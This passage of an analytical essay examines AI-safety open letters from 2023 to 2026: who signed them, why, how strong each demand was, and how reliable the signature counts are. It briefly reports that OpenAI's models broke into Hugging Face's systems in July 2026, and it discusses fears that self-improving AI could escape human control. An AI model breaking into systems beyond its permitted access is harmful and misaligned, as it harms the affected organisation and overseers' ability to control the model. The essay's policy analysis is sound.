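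Only fifteen employees of three large American companies signed, and fear may be part of the reason. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disagreed with the statement but encouraged colleagues who supported it to sign. He did not believe that signing would hurt their careers, and said that as far as he knew, nobody at OpenAI had felt any pushback after signing a petition for SB 1047, the California safety bill that the company opposed. His account offers some reassurance, but Tegmark's anonymous contact was evidently still worried, and employees may not find out for years whether signing hurt their chances of promotion.

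Tegmark offered worried employees a way to sign conditionally. They could email him to say, "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", where N was five, ten or whatever number made them comfortable.

Suppose eleven people at a company agree with the statement but none will sign alone. Three want at least two others to sign, four want at least five others, and four want at least ten. If all eleven email Tegmark, he can publish their names together, because each person then has ten colleagues on the list.

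The arrangement is fragile. If one of the boldest three doesn't write to him, ten people remain with nine colleagues each, which is too few for the four most cautious. The other six still have five colleagues each, which is enough for them, so they sign. If two of the boldest three don't write, every group falls short and nobody signs. Outsiders then can't tell whether the remaining nine agree with the text or reject it.

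Conditional signing protects people because their names stay private unless enough others join, although they must trust the organiser to keep the secret. It also replaces guesses about colleagues' opinions with a count. The numbers at the three companies do not show whether anybody accepted the offer. By the time of the institute's count, at least five Google DeepMind employees had signed, so someone there who wanted five colleagues on the list could have joined without any arrangement. Only four had signed at OpenAI, one too few for an employee with the same condition.

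*Regardless of X, you can still just sign* appealed to employees' loyalty to each other, arguing that each new signature from a company makes things easier for coworkers who have already signed. It also reminded employees that they could explain their position in up to 600 characters. It claimed that people in either of Tegmark's camps could sign, including those trying to make superintelligence safely. If that is true, the statement separates the camps less clearly than Tegmark thought.

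Some company staff did sign a strong demand in September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its signers included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic. They were asking for binding international rules, which Tegmark associates with camp B. But governments would choose the red lines, and a company could respect a ban on, say, AI control of nuclear weapons and still try to build superintelligence, which the October statement would have prohibited.

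### Vague terms, secret projects and public support

Barak objected to the statement because he thought it was "vague, hard to operationalize" and likely to produce bad laws, not because of his career. He argued that people have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence, let alone on how working towards it differs from developing AI in general. For example, a company might train a model to write software and find that the same training made it better at planning, persuasion and research.

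He also expected a prohibition to drive development into hiding. He thinks good outcomes depend on transparency, and wrote that "companies or nations developing AI in secret is terrible for safety." Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists, and a developer who is breaking the law is unlikely to report an accident.

This objection is stronger if projects are easy to hide. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, so inspections might catch them under a ban, but catching them would get harder if the same capabilities needed fewer chips each year. Companies also keep models secret without a ban, so the fair comparison is between how much secrecy there would be with a ban and how much without one. Barak did not estimate either.

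Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by saying the details could wait. His institute wanted to build political will for a ban first, then leave the definitions to experts and legislators. Many laws come about this way, but the approach is harder when the disputed definition determines whether the ban covers one hypothetical machine or most of an industry's current research.

Other people objected to the second condition for lifting the ban, "strong public buy-in". One signatory of the extinction statement said they would happily have signed this one too if its only condition had been scientific consensus. After decades in California, where voters decide many laws directly, they distrusted referendums, and they thought the public instinctively disliked free speech, immigration and free markets, which they considered clearly good. They conceded that the statement did not require a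 vote, but thought a vote was the most likely way to measure public approval.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shared some of this worry. He wrote that "progress shouldn't be subjected to a public veto" and that leaders might one day need to act without public support. He signed anyway because he thought the race was suicidal and the public was right to object to it. Another signer hesitated for the opposite reason, and feared that the statement appeared to allow superhuman AI once both conditions had been met. This person thought it would still be too dangerous in many such situations.

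All three disliked the same part of the text, but two signed because they were willing to overlook more. This doesn't mean they were more worried than the third.

The publicity put off some people who accepted the text. One signer received an announcement the next day with the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", and suspected that undecided employees of large technology companies would dislike its populism. The slogan suits the broadcasters and union leaders the institute was courting, but it's a poor way to recruit engineers at Google.

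### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House earlier that year, made the most discussed criticism. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any policy that carried it out "would not feel nice to sign". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of the argument.

Ball reasoned that a ban in one country would not stop the others, so somebody would still build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible. A worldwide ban would need an organisation that could stop projects anywhere, and he thought its "essentially unchecked power" would be worse. In his view, the signers had called for a ban without admitting that it would require such an organisation.

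The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent. He argued that people first establish that many of them care about something, and once everybody knows this, they can work out a plan. He compared this process to the campaign to abolish slavery. He also doubted that enforcement would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

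Tegmark gave the example of child labour, arguing that campaigners were right to demand a ban before anybody had precisely defined "child" and "labour". Ball replied that child labour is much easier to restrict, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. The first reply is sound as far as it goes. A government can protect its own children by banning child labour even if other countries do nothing, but a ban on superintelligence in one country would not protect anybody if another country built it.

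Ball's argument is weaker where it moves from worldwide enforcement to unchecked power. America and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by inspecting each other, without creating a world government. Another participant in the debate pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. The comparison with arms control works well while only a few countries or companies can afford the most powerful training runs. If thousands of groups could afford them, enforcement would have to reach much further and Ball's fear would become more realistic.

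In his reply to Alexander, Ball accepted the analogy with slavery and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the provision allowing superintelligence once it was proven safe, because he did not see how research could continue in practice under that rule. Somebody would have to decide which experiments to allow, and researchers might not be able to show that a system was safe without building something close to it.

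Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later led the *AI 2027* forecast, was surprised. He had assumed the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. He had signed because he considered the statement common sense, though he agreed it was not a detailed policy. He also remembered people at OpenAI saying they had to sell the public on human-level AI or they would not be allowed to build it.

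Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. He also complained that Ball had offered only two choices, an all-powerful global organisation or superintelligence as soon as anybody could build it. The second, he said, "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. Ball preferred to work on smaller, practical improvements. Nine months later, Ball publicly supported something closer to a third option.

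### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published a joint request to the American government, titled "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems earlier that month, and the news had alarmed many people in the industry. But the companies' leaders had started asking for something similar before they learned about the break-in. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI soon followed with a proposal for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary.

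The signers thought companies might be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would build better AI systems. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signers asked the government to back international work on technical and political ways "to deliberately pace the frontier".

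| | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop tools for slowing frontier AI |
| Addressee | Nobody by name | The US government |
| When anyone must slow down | Immediately, if they are building superintelligence | Only if somebody later decides to use the tools |
| Danger | From lost livelihoods to extinction | AI progress that people cannot understand or control |
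| Cost to a frontier company | It must abandon a central goal until both conditions are met | None yet |

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the letter's drafters for separating preparation from action and for writing "pace" instead of "pause". People could sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent, premature or probably unnecessary. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

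Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI. The list akrolsmir saved that day also includes Barak and Ball, who by then was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as well as Zaremba and Clinton, who had both signed the red lines call. The table compares the list with the institute's count for the superintelligence statement.

| Employer | Superintelligence statement | "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 |
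|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (Google DeepMind only) | 191 |
| Meta | None | 62 |

Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was still missing. He also quoted Andrew Trask's estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Trask divided slightly later counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The total reached 1,324, according to Willison.

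The option to sign anonymously explains only a little of the increase, because 867 people gave their names in July, compared with the 15 the institute had counted at the three companies. The milder request and the frightening news must both have helped, but the employees' incentives had also changed. Signing in October 2025 would have meant asking the government to forbid their employer's main project. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee could sign a text that the chief executive had already signed, and not signing may have been more awkward than signing.

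The signers' comments differ about as widely as those on the extinction statement. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he wanted any slowdown to be well planned, and feared that a badly planned one would do more harm than good. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted America to keep its lead. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, opposed stopping and hoped for a future with many superintelligences.

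Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers and said "they don't want a pause". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Eth alongside Ball, who said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

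Ball's two positions are more consistent than they look. In October he complained that the signers were committing to a ban without saying who would enforce it, and the request he signed in July was to work out the means of enforcement without committing anyone to use them. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Barak had wanted transparency and workable rules, and the July request is at least compatible with both.

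But Ball had also feared a global body with unchecked power, and tools that can slow every company in the world might need somebody powerful to operate them. Luke Drago, a signatory from the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and that people were more likely to design something better now than during a crisis.

### Whether the two camps survived

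The July list counts against the simplest version of Tegmark's theory, which holds that company employees were mostly in camp A and that camp A preferred voluntary commitments. More than a thousand employees asked the government to help create an international brake. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic went further in her comment and asked for immediate binding regulation. Many others turned out to share the view of those who had objected in October that they wanted coordination but would not make one careful company stop alone.

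A defender of Tegmark could reply that these people were still racing. They had asked someone else to develop a way to slow AI down and left open whether anybody should use it. Ball's version of a slowdown would let AI advance faster than it did in July 2026, so it might delay superintelligence only a little. The July signatures don't show whether the signers thought governments should prohibit superintelligence now, which was the question in the 2025 statement.

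Soares, who had signed the 2025 statement, thought the new one was progress but "still softpedaling". He disliked its opening about a dramatically better future because, in his view, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed like this about its safety. Instead of referring to buying time to "strengthen oversight", he would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers. If he is right, people in the companies are still divided, but between those willing to discuss stopping and those willing to discuss only speed. Some of the first group signed too. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, wrote that the world might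 soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

These people disagree most about whether a single company should stop. The July signers assumed that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful rival and makes nobody safer. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma. He said that once the danger is great enough, stopping is rational even if the others carry on, and each person or company that stops makes it easier for the next one. Irving did not consider this obvious, and said it depended on how dangerous the situation was. Mowshowitz did not quite agree in August, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

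In August, Bernie Sanders used the July request to ask AI companies to stop development on their own, although its signers had addressed it to the government and said that no company could do that. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, he said that the companies' top scientists had called for "a pause button", and he reminded the three men that their companies had each promised to halt development if it became too dangerous.

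Jacob Coxon's name is also on the July list. He resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and in the following days the heads of frontier companies themselves called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon would be difficult to assign to one camp for the whole summer. He may have held the same beliefs in July and September and changed his mind only about whether he could act on them inside the company.

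### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement that Amodei signed, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* about his company, Anthropic. The company was due to start selling shares to the public the next day, in a sale that raised more than $81 billion. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

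That attacks camp A's reasoning, as Tegmark had described it. Anthropic had the most signers in July, both in number and as a share of staff, and its chief executive had signed too. Its critics thought this made its conduct worse. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's complaint that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Somebody who believes a responsible company shouldn't stop alone could defend that change as honest. The center considered it a broken promise, made more serious because Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.

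Tegmark and Soares signed, as might be expected, and so did Irving. But the signers also included Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and the programmer George Hotz. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed too. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted that AI will destroy humanity, was listed first. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

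Signers didn't have to believe that AI could escape control, because the wording presents this as something *Anthropic* warns about. Soares could sign because he thought the warning was true and the company was ignoring it, while someone who thought it was false could sign because they believed the company was using it to gain power. The complaint that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" can also be read in more than one way. The center accused the company of weakening safety bills, but a supporter of open-weight models might have been thinking of rules that were too strict for smaller competitors.

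The statement does not call for a law, and its signers disagree about what Anthropic should do. Some would have it stop, while others would prefer it to publish its models. Émile Torres, who in 2023 had traced the extinction statement to a group of futurist movements, signed this one, which came from the same organisation.

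## People who signed one text and not another

Steve Wozniak signed the March 2023 letter calling for a halt to AI training and the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. He isn't among the known signers of the extinction statement, which didn't call for a halt or a ban. Sam Altman signed only the extinction statement. Altman's choices would make sense if the three texts expressed the same opinion at different strengths, but it would then be puzzling that Wozniak signed the two stronger texts and not the mildest.

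### Ranking the texts by strength

On that assumption, the extinction statement is the weakest text because it only calls for making the risk a priority. The superintelligence statement is stronger because it would forbid a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. The pause letter is the strongest because it would have stopped companies from training their next models.

Zvi Mowshowitz ranks the 2025 statement "in between the previous two letters" because it calls for more than making AI risk a priority but would let companies keep building ordinary AI. He also points out that its loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a sensible version of the ban would barely affect the industry during that time.

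If the ranking is right, anyone willing to sign a stronger text should also be willing to sign every weaker one. Sociologists call a set of questions with this property a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who developed the method in the 1940s. For example, a child who can do long division can nearly always add.

There are eight possible combinations of signatures on the three texts, and only four fit the ranking from weakest to strongest. In those four, a person signs nothing, only the extinction statement, the extinction and superintelligence statements, or all three. Anyone with a different combination signed a stronger text but not a weaker one.

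It is debatable which of the two texts is harder to sign. The pause was to last at least six months, while the proposed prohibition on superintelligence has no end date. A company head who plans to build superintelligence would lose far more from the prohibition than from delaying one model by half a year, and so might find the pause letter easier to sign.

It also assumes that people who make a demand accept the warning. The word "extinction" never appears in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and the institute mentions it in the preamble to the superintelligence statement only at the end of a list of dangers. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched could sign both demands and still refuse the warning, which is supposed to be the weakest text.

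### Twenty-one people and three texts

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Tristan Harris | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Absent | Signed | Signed |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Declined | Signed | Absent |
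| Dario Amodei | Absent | Signed | Absent |
| Demis Hassabis | Absent | Signed | Absent |
| Bill Gates | Declined | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Scott Aaronson | Declined | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Declined | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Bruce Schneier | Absent | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Emad Mostaque | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Daron Acemoglu | Signed | Absent | Signed |
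| Yuval Noah Harari | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Gary Marcus | Signed | Absent | Unconfirmed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Absent | Absent |
| Albert Wenger | Absent | Absent | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Declined | Declined | Absent |
| Timnit Gebru | Declined | Declined | Unconfirmed |

"Declined" means the person publicly criticised the text or explained a decision not to sign it. "Absent" means there is no record of the person signing or publicly refusing.

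Of all the texts, the extinction statement is the one for which it is least certain who did not sign. Mowshowitz says he signed it, but his name is not on the fullest available copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, from October 2024. Other people missing from that copy may therefore have signed too.

For the superintelligence statement, "unconfirmed" means only that Hardin's launch release does not name the person. The release names about 25 signers out of many thousands, and omits Mowshowitz and Harris. LeCun and Musk are listed as "absent" because the institute later counted no signers at Meta, where LeCun worked at the time, or at Musk's company xAI. Max Tegmark invited the other three company heads to sign, but they did not.

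Fourteen of the 21 people have a known answer for every text. The next table sorts them by signing pattern.

| Texts signed | Fits the ranking? | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | LeCun |
| Extinction only | Yes | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| Extinction and superintelligence | Yes | Hinton, Mowshowitz |
| All three | Yes | Bengio, Harris, Russell |
| Superintelligence only | No | Wenger |
| Pause only | No | Musk |
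| Pause and superintelligence | No | Acemoglu, Harari, Wozniak |
| Pause and extinction | No | Nobody |

Of the 21 people, nine fit the ranking and five do not. It is unclear whether the other seven signed in 2025. Gates, Aaronson, Yudkowsky and Schneier fit either way, because they signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Marcus is an exception either way, because he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Mostaque fits only if he signed in 2025, and Gebru only if she did not. There are therefore between six and eight exceptions.

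Nine of the fourteen people fitted an acceptable pattern, which is hardly better than chance. Of the fourteen, eight signed the extinction statement, nine the superintelligence statement and seven the pause letter. If they had decided about each text independently, at those rates, the chance of one person signing all three would be 8/14 × 9/14 × 7/14, or about 18%. Adding the other three acceptable patterns brings the total to roughly 55%, so seven or eight of the fourteen would have fitted by chance.

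The opposite ranking, with the pause letter as the easiest text to sign and the extinction statement as the hardest, fits eight of the fourteen, only one fewer than before. No single ranking by strength can fit everyone, because Altman and Hinton signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, while Acemoglu, Harari and Wozniak signed both demands but not the extinction statement.

### What the exceptions have in common

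All six definite exceptions signed at least one of the institute's demands but are missing from the extinction list. None is known to have publicly refused to sign the extinction statement. If only public refusals counted, the table would contain no definite exceptions, but it would also contain very little to test.

Some people may have demanded a halt or a ban but not signed a warning because they doubted the warning. The Decoder described the field in 2025 as divided between people who focus on existential risk and people who think such warnings are exaggerated or strategic. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still want to stop the companies. Harari, for example, said superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization", which would be a disaster that people could survive. Acemoglu, an economist who studies what automation does to workers,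 can object to a race to automate everything without believing it will lead to extinction.

It is also possible that nobody asked Wozniak, Acemoglu and Harari to sign the warning. The Center for AI Safety organised it, while the Future of Life Institute organised both demands. The institute could presumably approach anyone who had signed the pause letter again in 2025, but the center may not have been in contact with these three.

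The 21 people in the table are a poor sample for choosing between these explanations. They were included because they are well documented, and people become well documented partly by making surprising choices and explaining them. The 21 signers of the pause letter whom an earlier table sorted by kind are a somewhat fairer sample. They were also prominent, but they weren't selected for what they did afterwards. If the ranking held, all of them should have signed the extinction statement, but only eleven appear on the Center for AI Safety's list.

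All four signers from AI safety and existential-risk organisations are on it, as are two of the three campaigners, Harris and Aza Raskin. Of the five AI researchers, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto signed. Only two of the five technology founders signed, including Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. None of the three social scientists and historians signed, and neither did Marcus.

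This pattern seems to largely reflect who knew whom, since people who run AI safety organisations would have heard from both organisers. But the Center for AI Safety also reached well beyond that circle. Its list includes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, so it evidently didn't ignore economists in general, although it may never have contacted Acemoglu.

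People's stated beliefs explain some of the missing signatures. Peter Stone, who wasn't personally concerned about existential dangers, is not on the extinction list. But neither is James Koppel, who worried mainly about extinction. Moshe Vardi signed both 2023 texts despite his objections to the pause letter. Three of Struckman and Kupiec's other interviewees, Barto, Phillip Isola and Benjamin Rosman, also signed both.

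Distrust of AI companies only partly explains who signed which text. The pause letter criticizes "unelected tech leaders", and several of them signed the extinction statement, so someone who distrusts those leaders might prefer the first text to the second. Marcus fits this pattern well. Gebru distrusts the companies at least as much as he does, but she rejected both texts, and Bengio signed everything even though he worried about a few companies gaining too much power.

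Concern with present harms doesn't explain who signed either. Marcus and Gebru both complained about systems already in use, but they disagreed about the pause letter, partly because Gebru objected to its organiser. An explanation would also have to include people's opinions of the organiser.

Adding enough dimensions would make everybody fit. For example, one could place the texts along a line, with the extinction statement at one end, the superintelligence statement in the middle and the pause letter at the other end, and suppose that people sign whatever is close enough to their own position. All fourteen complete cases fit this theory, but that is weak evidence for it, because it rules out only one of the eight possible patterns, signing both ends and skipping the middle. Even if the choices had been independent, only one or two people in the group would have done that. Mostaque would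 be a counterexample if he did not sign the superintelligence statement in 2025.

The safest conclusion is that agreeing with a warning and backing a demand are different decisions. It is much harder to tell from names alone whether people signed one text and not another mainly because of distrust, concern about present harms, or whom the organizers contacted. A few people in the table have given reasons, which sometimes differ from what their signing pattern suggests.

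### Four people who signed the warning but not the pause letter

Hinton, Gates, Aaronson and Mowshowitz all fit the ranking, which implies that each accepted the warning and found the pause too strong.

Hinton still worked at Google when the pause letter came out in March 2023, and he left before the extinction statement. His job may have kept him from signing the letter, so his absence doesn't by itself show that he opposed a pause. But after leaving, he told Reuters that pausing research was unrealistic. By October 2025 he was a prominent supporter of a prohibition, named in the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). He may have thought a ban on superintelligence more realistic than a halt to all large training runs, or he may have become more willing to ask for unrealistic things.

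Gates objected to the pause letter in April 2023, telling Reuters that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". His objection was to a partial halt, so it doesn't show whether he would have supported one that bound everybody. By early June he had signed the extinction statement, which contains no request to any particular group. The two decisions are consistent, but they don't show at what point a warning would become a demand he couldn't accept. His objection to the pause letter also doesn't predict whether he would sign the superintelligence statement, which likewise names no group.

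In the title of his blog post on the pause letter, Aaronson asked that any shutdown of AI scaling be "for a coherent reason". He asked the signers why they had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how they would know that it was safe to start again. He also wondered whether their argument would have applied to the printing press or almost any other new technology.

When he criticised the pause letter, Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, although the Center for AI Safety lists him only by his university post. His objections would be reasonable from someone with no connection to OpenAI, but the pause would have stopped OpenAI's next big project. His questions don't apply to the extinction statement, which proposes no pause. The superintelligence statement addresses his question about when to start again by requiring scientific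 consensus and public support, though he might still ask how anyone would recognise a consensus.

Mowshowitz has given the longest explanation. In March 2023 he was happy that the pause letter existed, though he declined to sign it. Two and a half years later he wrote of that first reaction, "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He now thinks the letter did harm because it weakened the better statement that followed it, and because for years afterwards opponents used it "as a club with which to browbeat or mock" people who warned about advanced AI. They usually claimed that anyone worried about future systems must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he says is mostly untrue.

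Sriram Krishnan's "Stop AI" remark about the superintelligence statement is some evidence for this. But opponents could have used Yudkowsky's TIME essay to greater effect. The pause letter also doesn't seem to have done the extinction statement much damage at the time, since even Altman signed the statement after criticising the letter.

Mowshowitz was "happy to sign" the extinction statement, which he considered a very good sentence. He was less satisfied with the superintelligence statement and, like Nate Soares, would have worded it differently, but he signed to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". In 2023 he had declined to sign a letter because of its flaws. The flaws may have been smaller in 2025, or he may have become more forgiving.

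Mowshowitz's view of the remedy also mattered. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he would have opposed forcing the companies to slow down, because he thought it was too early and the available tools were poor. He wanted the companies to move people and money into safety research, which he believed would benefit each company even if its rivals did nothing. Of these four people, he is closest to the hypothetical person in the ranking, because he accepted the danger, rejected a general pause and was willing to forbid the most dangerous project.

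### Schneier's second thoughts

Schneier also fits the ranking, but its assumption about what signing the extinction statement meant is wrong in his case. He did not think AI would cause human extinction, and had taken the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean that the risk was serious but no cause for panic.

About half of the statement's 22 words compare AI with other dangers, so a security expert who spends his time ranking threats could reasonably read it as a ranking. But the word "extinction" distinguished it from other calls to take AI seriously, and newspapers put that word in their headlines.

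Bruce Schneier's name was still on the Center for AI Safety's list in October 2024, more than a year after he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. A reader who saw only the lists would wrongly conclude that Schneier believed in that risk and that Ken Holstein, who withdrew from the pause letter after a day, had never signed it.

In the table, Schneier's "signed" counts as acceptance of the extinction warning. If that entry were changed to "no" to match his stated opinion, he would fit the ranking just as well, as someone who signed none of the texts, unless he also signed in 2025. The test can therefore give the same result even when an entry misrepresents what a person believes.

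### Musk, Marcus and Wenger

Musk's choices are the oddest because the only text he signed, the March 2023 call for a pause, is supposedly the strongest. They make more sense if the strength of a demand depends on who has to obey it. A pause in March 2023 would have stopped OpenAI, which he had left, while his own company, xAI, was a few weeks old and had nothing to pause. By October 2025 xAI was training frontier models, and a prohibition on superintelligence would have applied to it directly.

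If Tegmark was right that Musk wanted a pause but would not drop out of the race alone, the superintelligence statement proposed roughly what Musk wanted, a rule for the whole industry. Musk did not sign it, which counts against Tegmark's account, though not decisively, since Musk may have doubted that a statement would ever become a rule. His absence from the extinction statement is harder to interpret, because signing would have done xAI no harm and two of the company's other founders signed.

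Marcus is easier to understand, and he seems the most likely of this group to care about a different problem from the one in the extinction statement. His complaint in March 2023 was about irresponsible companies and unreliable systems, and it doesn't depend on a machine being clever enough to wipe out humanity.

He asked for rules in the pause letter, in his Senate testimony in May and in the treaty letter in October. The only text he seems to have skipped, the Center for AI Safety's statement, didn't ask for any. This suggests that he judged such texts by what they would make companies do. But his record, including his alarm at companies' behaviour, would look the same if the Center had never invited him to sign.

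Wenger, a venture capitalist, signed the superintelligence statement but is not on the 2024 list of signatories to the extinction statement. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, he wrote that any good future depended on reversing global warming and avoiding existential risk from superintelligence. That claim is at least as strong as the extinction statement, so his absence from the list probably doesn't mean that he disagreed with it.

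He had "held off" on earlier appeals for a pause because he hoped the companies would make more progress on controlling AI and society would make more progress on preparing for it. In the meantime he paid for research himself, helping start a group of philosophers working on AI and funding the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's work on consciousness and free will. He was also interested in the idea that developers should raise models as parents raise children, instead of merely training them. He says he looked for people to work on a version of this but found nobody excited about it until other researchers published promising early results.

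He changed his mind about signing when, over the course of a month, he came to think that AI's capabilities had moved "way beyond what anyone is prepared for". He called signing a petition "a small act" but thought staying silent had become wrong. He wanted research like the work he was funding to have more time before AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

Wenger describes the superintelligence statement as a call for a pause on developing superintelligence, and his post explains why he no longer holds back from such calls. He evidently saw it as a strong demand that he had to work up to. Russell and Mowshowitz, who also signed it, don't regard it as a call for a pause. People who disagree about how strong a text is can't all be using the same ranking when they decide whether to sign it.

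His post is undated, and he may have signed in 2026, months after the launch. The timing matters because the table lists decisions from different years side by side, as if people had made them at the same time. Wenger might have refused the superintelligence statement in 2023 and signed the pause letter in 2026. Timing also matters for people whose positions seem unchanged. Altman signed only the extinction statement, but in July 2026 he described the Hugging Face break-in as the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to Semafor, and OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier".

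Mowshowitz has suggested asking the people who signed the extinction statement whether they would sign it again. He expected some awkward answers, because he thought many of them had become much worse on AI risk since 2023. A refusal from someone like Altman would be far more informative than his absence from the 2025 list, because he had already signed the same statement.

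## How well the lists measure opinion

The three lists name only people who agreed to sign, whereas a survey would also record who was asked and who said no. The lists don't show how many people received an invitation and ignored it. They show that many people agreed, but not what fraction of any group those people were. Even the number who agreed is hard to establish.

### Counting the signatures

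AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers of the superintelligence statement on the day it came out. Later that day the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000. The total mixes two different groups, since the early signers were presumably people the institute had approached in private, and most of the others must have seen the statement in the news or on social media.

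| Date | Signatures | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | More than 700 | AFP |
| Later that day | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, social media post |
| Within days | 32,214 | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Late October | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety, newsletter |
| End of October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| 4 December | 106,385 | The institute's list of its open letters |
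| 12 February 2026 | 134,015 | The same list |
| 17 June 2026 | 134,015 | The same list |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, the statement's own page |

The statement can't have lost more than 62,000 signatures in six weeks, so the institute must have two counters that measure different things.

The smaller total includes 5,000 signatures from an identical petition run by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power. An earlier total of 70,008 also included them, and subtracting them leaves 65,008 people who signed through the institute. That is very close to the figure in the October newsletter, which may have left out Ekō's names. By July 2026 the total without Ekō was 66,390. If this reading is right, nearly everyone signed in the first ten days, and fewer than 1,400 people joined in the following nine months, despite much alarming news about AI.

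The larger counter doubled between October and February, then showed exactly the same number in June, which suggests that it had stopped working or that nobody was updating it. It may have counted every submitted form, including duplicates and unconfirmed addresses. It may also have counted more of Ekō's supporters, since 5,000 is a suspiciously round number. When the Future of Life Institute statement launched, someone who linked to it in a forum post guessed that Ekō's version had lighter checks and fed into the total. The smaller figure is safer to quote because the institute displays it beside the statement and says what it includes.

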